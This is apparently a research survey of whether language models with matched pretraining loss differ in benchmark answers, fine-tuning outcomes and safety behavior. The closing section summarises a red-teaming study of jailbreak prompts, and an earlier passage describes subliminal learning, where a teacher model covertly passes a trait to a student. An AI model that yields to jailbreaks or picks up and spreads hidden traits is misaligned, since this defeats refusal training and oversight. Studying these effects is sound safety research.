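Many predictions can change with little effect on the loss because most of the changes are between near-ties. Suppose a model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and a small change in the weights swaps them, which changes the model's top prediction. The loss at that position rises by 0.033 nats if the first token comes next in the text and falls by the same amount if the second does. Over thousands of such positions, these increases and decreases nearly cancel.

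A model's choice of token changes more easily when the raw scores of its top two candidates, before conversion into probabilities, are close. For the choice to change, at least one token's score must move by at least half the gap between the top two scores. So when a model strongly prefers one token, a small difference in weights doesn't change its choice.

Suppose two models take the same benchmark, and let b be the share of questions that only the first gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. Their accuracies differ by b − c, but they give different answers to at least b + c of the questions. If b equals c, their scores are identical, however large b and c are. Each PIQA question has one right and one wrong option, so every changed answer is either a gain or a loss. Since the score was unchanged, the 28 changes were 14 gains and 14 losses.

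An exact tie is partly luck. If each of 28 changed answers is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score will typically move by about √28, or 5 questions, which is 2.6 points on a 200-question test. It will stay the same about 15% of the time. On a test with 10,000 questions and the same share of changed answers, the typical movement is only 0.37 points. Larger benchmarks measure a model's score more precisely, which also makes disagreement between models harder to see in their scores.

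High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If each model answers a fraction *p* of the questions correctly, the fraction that both answer correctly is at least 2*p* − 1. That minimum is 90% of the questions at 95% accuracy, but 20% at 60% accuracy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the extreme case with two fine-tuned models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, both score 60%, and agree on 20% of their predictions.

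*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether three models with different seeds gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Results were stable across seeds for most constructions. The few that varied more tended to be ones the models handled less well, with accuracies around 75%, where chance is 50%.

Models also differ more on unusual inputs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned on several language tasks. On ordinary test examples, pairs of copies usually agreed more than 90% of the time, and using different pretraining seeds lowered agreement by only 1 to 2 points. On sentence pairs designed to defeat a common shortcut, agreement was 88% for copies from the same pretraining run and 82% for copies from different runs.

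### Score gaps between loss-matched models

Differences in individual answers don't always cancel out in a model's total score. Allen-Zhu, in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer eight times with different seeds, using 100 billion tokens each time. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 points on other multiple-choice tests. They varied by 8 and 9 points on two tests that ask for facts stated in a document. The variation was similar when only the initial weights changed and the data order stayed the same.

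These gaps are a baseline for judging any other change to a model. In *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) changed a transformer's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. They replaced the exponential function in attention with approximations that take less computation. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 2.5 billion tokens, keeping the data and optimizer the same.

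A version of the model that approximates the exponential with 16 straight segments had almost the same loss as the exact version, but did slightly worse on BLiMP, a test of grammar.

| Models compared | Difference in loss | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and 16-segment attention, first seed | 0.0003 nats | 1.26 points on BLiMP |
| Exact and 16-segment attention, second seed | 0.0011 nats | 0.57 points on BLiMP |
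| Two seeds of the exact model | 0.008 and 0.016 nats on two other text collections | 1.57 points on LAMBADA |
| Eight seeds of Allen-Zhu's transformer | Small | Up to 4 points on LAMBADA |

The approximation changed the score by no more than a new seed can. The differences between seeds in the two studies are also consistent. If Allen-Zhu's 4 points are the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, and the scores are normally distributed, two runs chosen at random would differ by about 1.6 points on average, which is the difference Zhu and colleagues saw between their two exact models.

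There are some signs of a real difference on grammar. With the first seed, the versions with 2, 4, 16 and 32 segments all scored significantly worse than the exact model on BLiMP, although their losses were within about 0.01 nats of its loss. Random variation between seeds would be unlikely to explain this if the four comparisons were independent, but they all used the same exact model, which may have had a good seed for grammar. With the second seed, the gap for the 16-segment version was half as large, and its 95% interval just included zero.

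Among the versions with nearly the same loss as the exact model, 8 of 35 benchmark comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The approximation scored lower in six of these and higher in two. Versions with much higher loss scored lower in all 35 of their comparisons, and the worst version, 0.89 nats behind, lost between 4 and 19 points. Loss therefore predicted the large differences well, but when the gap in loss was below about 0.01 nats, it no longer reliably predicted which model would score higher.

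A developer who trains two designs once each can't tell whether a 2-point gain at equal loss comes from the design or the random seed.

### When the architectures differ

Llama and Mamba models with equal loss scored nearly the same on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. The questions in those tests are short and require little exact copying from the prompt.

One would expect transformers and state-space models to differ at copying. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, while a state-space model such as Mamba can use only what it has kept in its fixed-size memory. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues reported that state-space models copy long strings less accurately than transformers.

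More recent results are similar. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with Mamba2 and two other models that use a running memory. One test hid five sentences giving people's birth years in a Wikipedia passage and required the model to report one of the years. The transformers did better even when the passage had no more than 500 tokens. The other models also trailed on the two document tests, by a wider margin than on the other benchmarks. Adding small layers that mix information between neighboring tokens helped these models but did not close the gap.

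The models with a running memory fell behind because they stored and retrieved information inaccurately, not because their memory was too small. In a synthetic task where the model has to follow a chain of links, the whole input contains fewer than 1,700 bits of information, and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers. Small errors in finding the first link made it harder to find the next, and transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. The models with a running memory did better at storing facts, fitting about 40% more from synthetic biographies into the same number of weights.

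A model that predicts more facts from its own weights could easily have the same pretraining loss as one that copies better from the text in front of it, because the two strengths could cancel in the average. Allen-Zhu did not test this, because all the architectures were trained on the same data for the same number of steps rather than to equal loss. Allen-Zhu does warn that state-space models often reach a lower perplexity early in training, through rapid memorization, and still do poorly on complex reasoning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues matched the losses but didn't test copying. The weakness at retrieval is therefore well supported, and it probably persists at equal loss, though this is unproven.

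Zhu and colleagues found a small example in transformers. They compared two coarse approximations of attention that computed their outputs with the same formula but learned by different rules. One ended training with a loss about 0.02 nats lower than the other, but it trailed the exact model by more on a copying test. They ran this test with only one seed.

They also found that losses can match under the conditions of training but differ under others. A version that approximated the exponential with two straight segments was 0.005 nats worse than the exact model on a set of Wikipedia articles. When the researchers replaced the approximation in the trained model with the exact exponential, the model became 1.8 nats worse. Its weights had adapted to the approximation, which comparing the original losses would not have revealed.

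### Whether disagreement shrinks with scale

Larger models should generally agree more. As excess loss falls, two models can differ less, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models ended up closer together. Rising accuracy also limits disagreement.

The size of the effect is hard to judge from the studies so far. Disagreement was 35.7% in the 77-million-parameter model and 2.3% in OLMo-1B, but this drop can't be attributed to scale alone. OLMo-1B had already finished its original pretraining, and Liu, Xie and colleagues continued it at a peak learning rate 40 times lower than the small model's. Sensitivity was closely tied to the learning rate in the small model, so the lower rate may explain much of the difference. The text and tokenizer also differed.

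A tiny change in weights is also a milder test than a new seed, which usually changes the data order too. Two copies of an OLMo-1B checkpoint, trained on different batches for 200 steps with another optimizer, disagreed on the most likely token at 13.3% of positions early in the run and at 3.0% near its end. The copies shared all their earlier training, so two models trained separately from the start would probably disagree more.

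The score gap between seeds does not clearly shrink as models get larger, at least over the sizes tested. Zhu and colleagues' two seeds at 124 million parameters differed on LAMBADA by about as much as two seeds of Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter model would be expected to, although the larger model trained on 40 times as much text. In the PolyPythias runs, the only unstable seeds were at the largest size.

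Developers also replace benchmarks that models have mastered, because a benchmark on which every model scores 95% is not much use for comparing them. They move to questions that models get right about half the time, and two models with the same score on those questions can disagree on nearly all of them. Models should likewise keep disagreeing on some rare words and unusual inputs. Larger models may agree on more of these, but the training text will still give them little guidance on others.

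Testing this directly would mean pretraining a large model several times. The largest such set that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 210 billion tokens, and its checkpoints are not public. Two loss-matched runs of a current frontier model would probably agree on common words and easy questions, but how often they would disagree on hard questions is unknown.

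## Do models with equal loss respond alike to fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning may change two loss-matched models in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT, where copies fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to share a gender bias. The pretraining runs presumably had equal losses, but a cleaner test would use models whose losses are known to match.

### Models at the lowest possible loss

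The entropy of ordinary text is uncertain, so Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated their own text. They made one dataset with a random grammar that builds sentences as trees, one with a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that each emit a word), and one with an existing language model restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compute the lowest loss any model could reach on each dataset, which was 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats respectively.

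Liu and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does, then tested them on the structure behind the text, for example by having them predict which grammatical symbol was at a given place in a sentence's tree. They often used a linear probe, freezing the model and training only one new layer on its representations. They report that the effect also appeared with full fine-tuning.

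Models with almost the same loss performed differently on these tasks. When training continued after the loss had stopped improving, accuracy rose another 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov data. Larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three datasets. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with an extra objective designed to harm downstream accuracy without changing the loss. The table compares this model with a normal one on two of the grammar tasks; both have 235 million parameters.

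| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training altered to harm downstream accuracy | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is an imaginary model that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities for its hidden tokens. It has perfect loss but the worst accuracy of the three. The normally trained model must therefore have encoded the sentence's structure in a form that one added layer could use more easily than the correct probabilities.

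The two trained models had excess losses of 0.008 and 0.010 nats, so by the earlier direct limit their predictions can differ by at most about 0.13 on average, where 1 is complete disagreement. Their accuracy still differed by 7 points on both tasks. Low excess loss limits how differently two models predict text, but not how much their representations differ in usefulness for a new task.

No developer would use the harmful objective, so that comparison proves only that such pairs of models exist. Longer training and larger models are ordinary choices, and they had similar effects. The main weakness of this evidence is that real models never get this close to the minimum. Liu and colleagues say that the effect is most prominent there, partly because the losses can no longer differ. Far from the minimum, differences in loss explain more of the differences in ability, but two models with equal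 loss can differ in ability at least as much as they could near it.

### Flatness and free energy

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness. A model sits in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot. If we add random noise with variance s² to every weight of a model at a minimum, the loss rises on average by about

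$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, is their measure of flatness. It was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the altered one, so the same small noise would do about 2.4 times as much damage to the altered model. On a third grammar task, the flatter model scored 55.7% and the sharper one 50.2%. Among models of different sizes, Tr(H) fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

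Ordinary training finds flat regions because text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero on nearly every token, so each batch of text still changes the weights after the average loss has stopped falling. Liu and colleagues prove that at the minimum, the size of these changes in each direction matches the curvature of the loss in that direction. As a result, the weights drift slowly toward flatter regions. This would explain why accuracy kept improving while the loss stayed the same.

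They also give a small example in which flatness provably helps. The text consists of balanced strings of brackets with one bracket hidden. A network can recover the hidden bracket by counting left and right brackets, which takes two neurons, or by combining many random neurons whose outputs mostly cancel. Both solutions have zero loss, but only counting also works on unbalanced strings, and it is the flattest solution. In large language models, the evidence linking flatness to adaptability is correlational.

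Another criterion counts how many good solutions lie near a checkpoint. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, use the free energy, which for large datasets is approximately

$$F \approx nK + \lambda \log n.$$

Here K is the checkpoint's excess loss, n is the number of training examples, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when more nearby weight settings have almost as low a loss. Between two checkpoints with the same loss, the criterion picks the one with the lower λ.

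It can even pick the checkpoint with the higher loss. Suppose checkpoint 1 has a loss that is ΔK lower than checkpoint 2's but a coefficient that is Δλ higher. For a fine-tuning set of m examples, the criterion prefers checkpoint 2 when

$$\frac{m}{\log m} < \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta K},$$

where M is the largest factor by which any example is more common in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data. If ΔK is 0.01 nats, Δλ is 500 and M is 5 (invented numbers), the right side is 10,000, and checkpoint 2 wins for fine-tuning sets of up to about 117,000 examples. With more data than that, the lower loss matters more.

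Munn and Wei tested the idea on image classifiers, which they trained on 64 classes with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, then fine-tuned on 20 new classes. The pretraining losses often ended at similar values, but the free energy still correlated at −0.82 with accuracy after fine-tuning, and at −0.89 when fine-tuning used only five examples of each new class. Two other measures predicted accuracy less well. But this was a small network whose main layers stayed nearly frozen during fine-tuning, and Munn and Wei say the free energy is hard to compute for models with tens of billions of parameters.

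### 278 runs that differ only in their seed

Flatness and size depend on a developer's choices, but the random seed isn't a choice in the same sense. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) measured the seed's effect on fine-tuning by pretraining the same small transformer 278 times.

The transformer had six layers and learned about an invented text world of 5,175 cities. Each city has a position on a map, but the text never gives it. The text contains only statements for seven geometric tasks, written in a short code, such as "the distance between city 6400 and city 8995 is 728". To do well, a model has to work out something like the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task: giving the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities.

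Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle, so random guessing scores 6% and always giving the most common angle scores 10%.

The final pretraining losses of all the runs were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%, and 216 scored 20.5% or lower, the level Yang and Park treat as no generalization.

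Loss accounted for only about 17% of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions, with a correlation of −0.41. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 good ones, about as many as a random draw would give. Accuracy on questions like the fine-tuning examples was no better a guide, because the median model got 89% of those right.

A 5% band could be as wide as 0.05 nats here, more than the tolerance for loss-matched models, so Yang and Park ran a stricter test. For 266 of the runs, they took the checkpoint that first reached a held-out loss of 0.960 ± 0.005 and fine-tuned it for half as long. These models are loss-matched by any reasonable standard, but their accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45%. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with that of the finished models, so whatever separates good runs from bad ones was already present at that checkpoint.

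Chance events during fine-tuning don't explain most of the spread either. Across 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the choice of pretraining run explained 74% of the variance. Yang and Park also took ten runs and combined the initial weights of each with the data order of every other. Neither the weights nor the data order of a good run did especially well in new combinations, so a good outcome seems to depend on how the two interact.

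### Copying a representation and copying outputs

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in how well they had reconstructed the map. To test this, they added each city's true coordinates to some models' internal activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. It stayed at 17% when they added the coordinates of the wrong cities, so the models needed the correct map and not just a fixed label for each city. This experiment used a slightly different setup, so its figures are comparable only with one another.

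They then tried to transfer a good run's map to a bad run. First, they continued pretraining the bad run (the recipient) on ordinary text, with an added penalty that pulled its fifth-layer activations toward those of the good run (the teacher). Next, they fine-tuned the recipient with the penalty still on. For comparison, they trained other copies of the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same text.

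The table gives accuracy on mixed questions for two bad runs and for a model whose pretraining text never mentioned cities from both groups in the same statement. The last row gives the divergence between the recipient's and teacher's predictions after copying the outputs, with the value before copying in brackets.

| | Bad run 1 | Bad run 2 | Model that never saw the groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
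| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| After copying the teacher's outputs | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| After copying the teacher's representation | 28% | 27% | 32% |
| Divergence from the teacher | 0.026 nats (0.060) | 0.021 nats (0.095) | 0.020 nats (0.275) |

Copying the outputs brought the recipients' predictions much closer to the teacher's, but it did not help with fine-tuning. This result bears most directly on loss. If two models already predict the pretraining text about equally well, making their predictions on that text more alike need not make them respond to fine-tuning in the same way.

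Copying the representation only partly worked, with recipients reaching 27% to 32% accuracy, far below the 90% of the models that had the true map. The penalty also had to stay on during fine-tuning. Without it, one recipient's accuracy peaked at 20% and then fell to 13%. Pulling a bad run toward its own earlier representation gave no such gain, so the benefit came from the teacher's representation and not just from limiting change. When Yang and Park used 274 different runs as teachers for one recipient, the recipient's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's quality.

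Almost every model fit the fine-tuning examples because fine-tuning can overwrite a poor representation to suit them. Runs whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalize worst. When Yang and Park limited how fast the representation could change, accuracy on questions like the fine-tuning examples varied more, from 10% to 86%, and better predicted accuracy on the mixed questions. If a developer knows only that two models learned the fine-tuning task, they can't tell whether one had to damage its representation to do it.

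### The same test in small language models

A six-layer model of an invented map is very different from a language model, so Yang and Park repeated part of the work with the ten public Pythia runs at 160 million parameters and the ten at 410 million. These are the runs that had similar benchmark scores across seeds but often gave different answers.

The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 made-up people lives and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also gave their country. The models were then tested on the countries of the other 160, which requires combining two facts. Random guessing among the 20 countries would score 5%. The smaller models scored 21% to 32% and the larger ones 30% to 54%, depending on the pretraining seed.

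In the worst of the smaller runs, ordinary fine-tuning gave 22%, pulling the run toward its own representation at a deep layer gave 26%, and copying a strong run's representation from the same layer gave 40%. At 410 million parameters, copying from deep layers raised one weak run from 28% to 47–56% and another from 37% to 48–55%. Copying from early layers added little or nothing, and so did copying outputs, even though it made the models agree with the teacher on 92–96% of next tokens.

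The replication is partial in several ways. Yang and Park matched these runs by recipe and size, not by measured loss, and two of the ten larger runs had loss spikes during pretraining, which may account for some of the wider range. The ranges also come from one fine-tuning seed per run. One of the two larger teachers scored only 30% under ordinary fine-tuning, but Yang and Park chose it because it did well when they restrained changes to its representation. So "strong" here describes what a run can do under favorable training, which its ordinary fine-tuning score may not reflect.

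The experiments did not show which property of a representation makes it good. Ten simple measurements on the pretrained models, including the loss and several summaries of the map's shape, predicted the outcome weakly at best. The best predictor was a linear probe trained to predict the new task's answer from the frozen model, but the top tenth of models by probe score contained only 7 of the 15 good runs. The tenth with the lowest loss contained 2.

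### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

If the state of the weights matters as well as the loss, a model with a lower loss could do worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report such a case in OLMo-1B, an open model with public checkpoints. The base model improved steadily throughout its 3 trillion tokens of training. But after fine-tuning on instruction data, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% lower on science questions. Its performance was back at the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

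The comparison isn't between loss-matched models. It is evidence of something stronger, that the order of two models by loss can reverse after fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for various lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions. They also analyze a simple linear network that learns the features of a task one by one, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by about

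$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma,$$

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. The weak features, which the network learns last, cost more in fragility than they add in accuracy.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate fell throughout, so later checkpoints differ in more than the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate is the cause, because it lets a model settle into sharper regions of the loss landscape. They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and found that, at the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates had forgotten more of their general abilities. The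 larger steps rotate the representation further from the pretrained one per unit of loss removed. Equal fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't guarantee equal abilities either.

Developers lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining because doing so lowers the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. For each measure, the table compares the constant-rate result with the best result from several schedules that lower the rate.

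| Model size | Pretraining loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 nats higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 nats higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The models trained with a constant learning rate were also in flatter regions of the loss landscape. A gain of 0.3 points is too small to be convincing without repeated runs. The result at 8 billion parameters is more persuasive, because the model with the higher loss did better after fine-tuning, and the loss gap is about ten times what a new seed produces. Yano and colleagues report the same pattern after adding a further stage of training on selected data, and after training for 2 trillion tokens.

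Overtraining doesn't seem inevitable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B and reduced it by shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also helped. A model's response to fine-tuning therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a gentler method may hide a difference between two base models that an abrupt switch would reveal.

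### What a student model inherits from its teacher

Developers increasingly fine-tune models on text that other models wrote, and the effect of that text may depend on the starting weights. Cloud and colleagues, in *Nature* in 2026, found that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to the trait, which they call subliminal learning. In one example, they gave a teacher a strong preference for cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers came to prefer cats too. According to Yang and Park's summary, this happens only when the teacher and student share a base model.

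A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's training moves them by a small amount δ. On an input x, the teacher's outputs then change by J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs on x, its weights move in proportion to J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

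$$\delta^{\top}J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta = \lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever x is about, and usually moves partly in the same direction. If the student started from other weights, its derivatives would differ and it could move the opposite way. Two base models with equal loss but different seeds could therefore respond differently to fine-tuning on the same harmless-looking file, with only the one that shares the teacher's starting weights picking up the trait.

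Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the original weights, which stay fixed. Transmission was strongest when these matrices were medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on whether the fine-tuning and test prompts matched. The calculation above covers full fine-tuning but guarantees only a push in the teacher's direction, which may be too weak to change behavior. If the criticism is right, subliminal learning is an unreliable channel, though it may still matter because developers use LoRA widely.

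*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that traits transfer in groups, so a student can pick up traits related to the one its teacher had. These groups appeared in every model the paper analyzes. Early in training, the effects of similar traits are hard to tell apart.

### Whether scale and long post-training remove the differences

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short fine-tuning. Developers now train far larger models and post-train them for much longer, on many tasks, often with reinforcement learning. Someone who relies on loss to compare models could argue that this extra training removes the differences between models with equal loss.

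Some results suggest that models with similar loss do respond alike to fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average downstream scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Yano and colleagues' six 8-billion-parameter models with falling learning rates ended with losses within 0.02 nats of one another. Their average scores differed by up to 2.3 points before fine-tuning and 0.8 afterward. The tests before and after were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap did not grow.

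Free energy gives a reason to expect that, with enough fine-tuning data, the choice between two checkpoints with equal loss hardly matters for the task in that data. On a fine-tuning set of m examples, a difference Δλ between the checkpoints adds about Δλ(log m)/m nats per example to the difference in their free energies. With the hypothetical Δλ of 500, that is 0.46 nats for 10,000 examples and less than 0.001 for 10 million.

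The objection is weakest on that last condition. In Yang and Park's experiments, nearly all the models did well on questions like those they had trained on, but they differed on questions that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. No post-training dataset can cover everything users will ask.

Supplying the missing data late may not help either. Yang and Park took models that had never seen the two groups of cities together, continued training them on all seven original tasks with both groups mixed, and then fine-tuned them on the angle task. None of 25 such runs rose above the no-generalization level, although copying a better model's representation did work. The failed runs count against the idea that later training can repair any representation, but they don't show a difference between loss-matched models, because these models had different pretraining data from the others.

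The evidence on how model size affects these differences is mixed. OLMo-7B may have shown no overtraining because it was trained on fewer tokens relative to its size. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the onset depends on that ratio, which nobody has established, the 7-billion-parameter test stopped far too early to see it. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is much closer to the OLMo-1B onset, at about 1,900 per parameter. But the benefit of a constant learning rate was larger at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and Pythia models trained from different seeds differed more on the two-fact test at 410 million parameters than at 160 million.

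Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously erase the effects of pretraining. *EvoLM* (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens and tested them after supervised fine-tuning, with and without reinforcement learning. The gains from more pretraining shrank, and the paper reports that very large budgets might even lower performance. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), small disturbances early in fine-tuning led copies of the same language model to solutions separated by a barrier of higher loss, and more pretraining did not always prevent this.

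Post-training probably brings loss-matched models closer together in average score on the tasks it trains directly, and more of it should bring them closer still. It has less effect on how they answer questions it doesn't cover, where differences between seeds can remain even when fine-tuning looks equally successful for every model. A developer can look for these differences in a small experiment that fine-tunes two base models on the same narrow task and tests both on cases missing from the fine-tuning data.

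## Do models with equal loss share safety-relevant behavior?

Post-training changes a model least in the cases it doesn't cover, and safety often depends on those cases. Developers teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests, but they can't foresee every wording that someone will try. They also can't train a software agent on every situation in which breaking a rule would let it finish its task faster. How a model behaves in such cases is a propensity, and the studies that found loss to be a good predictor tested only capabilities.

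The ideal experiment would pretrain several models to the same measured loss, post-train them identically and compare what they tend to do. One group of models comes close. Other researchers matched models on something else, such as scores after fine-tuning, all the training data except one kind of text, or ability on the tested task, so their results are less direct evidence about loss.

### How often a model fails, and on which prompts

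In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang and colleagues (2026) matched the data recipe and the post-training, and varied the pretraining seed. They took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection with three 1-billion-parameter models for each of 25 data recipes. The three models differ only in their seed, and each trained on 100 billion tokens. They put each of the 75 base models through the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

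The test used 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusal training. It excluded prompts that overlapped with the post-training data. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and an automatic judge marked every answer as a refusal or a failure to refuse. This gave each model a failure rate for each prompt.

Averaging such a list gives the model's failure rate but doesn't show which prompts the model fails on. As with benchmark answers, two models can have the same failure rate and fail on different prompts.

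To compare the patterns, Chang and colleagues correlated the lists of every pair of models. Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. They corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation r by the models' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here ρ is the estimated correlation between a model's list and a second list made from fresh answers by the same model. In one comparison, the raw correlation between copies of the same base model was 0.932. With a reliability ρ of about 0.946 for each copy, the corrected correlation is 0.985.

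The table gives the corrected correlations and two other comparisons. The third column covers prompts that get past one model at least 90% of the time and shows what share of them also do so with the other model. The last column covers jailbreak templates, which are reusable wordings that testers combine with many different requests. It shows how often two templates that differ by 10 to 20 points on one model rank in the opposite order on the other.

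| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Template rankings that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| One data recipe, different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Reordering the post-training examples hardly changed which prompts worked. A new pretraining run changed this much more, and also changing the data recipe made little further difference. Based on the squared correlations, one copy's failure rates account for 97% of the variance in another copy's, but only 66% for a different pretraining run on the same data.

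Models from different runs still have a lot in common. On the 10% of prompts that most often got past one model, a model from another run of the same recipe failed only about 7% less often. Some requests and templates are difficult for every model. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap between the correlation for copies and the correlation for separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Separate runs therefore differ mostly on particular combinations of template and request.

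As a simplified example, suppose two models each fail on 28% of prompts, with a correlation of 0.81 between their failures, and each prompt either always or never makes a given model fail. Both models then fail on about 24% of the prompts, and each fails alone on about 4%. A tester who found every failure of one model would miss about one in seven of the other's. For two copies of one run, the tester would miss about one in 90.

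The differences are distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues compared the list of failures from one copy of each base model with the lists from the second copies of all 75, and picked the most similar. This identified the right pretraining run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They identified the data recipe of a held-out run in only 24 of 50 cases.

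The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The 95% interval for the recipe's share is wide, from 12% to 70%, but the recipe clearly matters far more for how often a model fails than for which prompts cause failures. Average failure rates ranged from about 25% to 35% across the recipes. In the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, twelve models from three pretraining runs all failed between 27% and 30% of the time, under a slightly different correction for the judge's errors, but they didn't fail on the same prompts.

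Although the recipe influences the average, one model per recipe isn't enough to compare two recipes. Chang and colleagues found that in 23.4% of cases, comparing one model from each recipe gave the opposite order from comparing all six models per recipe.

### Models with measured, equal losses

Chang and colleagues measured loss only to check their own pretraining runs. They reran the most closely studied recipe four times. Two reruns used the same seed as one of the public models, so they had the same initial weights and data order as that model. Of the other two, one shared only that model's initial weights and the other only its data order, so they differed from each other in both.

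The table compares the reruns in pairs. The loss is averaged over eleven collections of held-out text, and the benchmark score over ten tests. The correlations come from the post-trained versions of each base model.

| Pair of reruns | Held-out losses | Benchmark averages | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 2.6489 and 2.6522 | 58.1% and 57.8% | 0.851 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 2.6480 and 2.6543 | 56.8% and 57.4% | 0.815 |

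These losses differ by 0.003 and 0.006 nats, so both pairs are loss-matched by any standard that applies to models of this size. The paired models also have the same data recipe and nearly the same benchmark scores. Yet their failures correlate about as weakly as those of any two runs on the same data, and far less than those of copies of one base model, which correlate at about 0.98.

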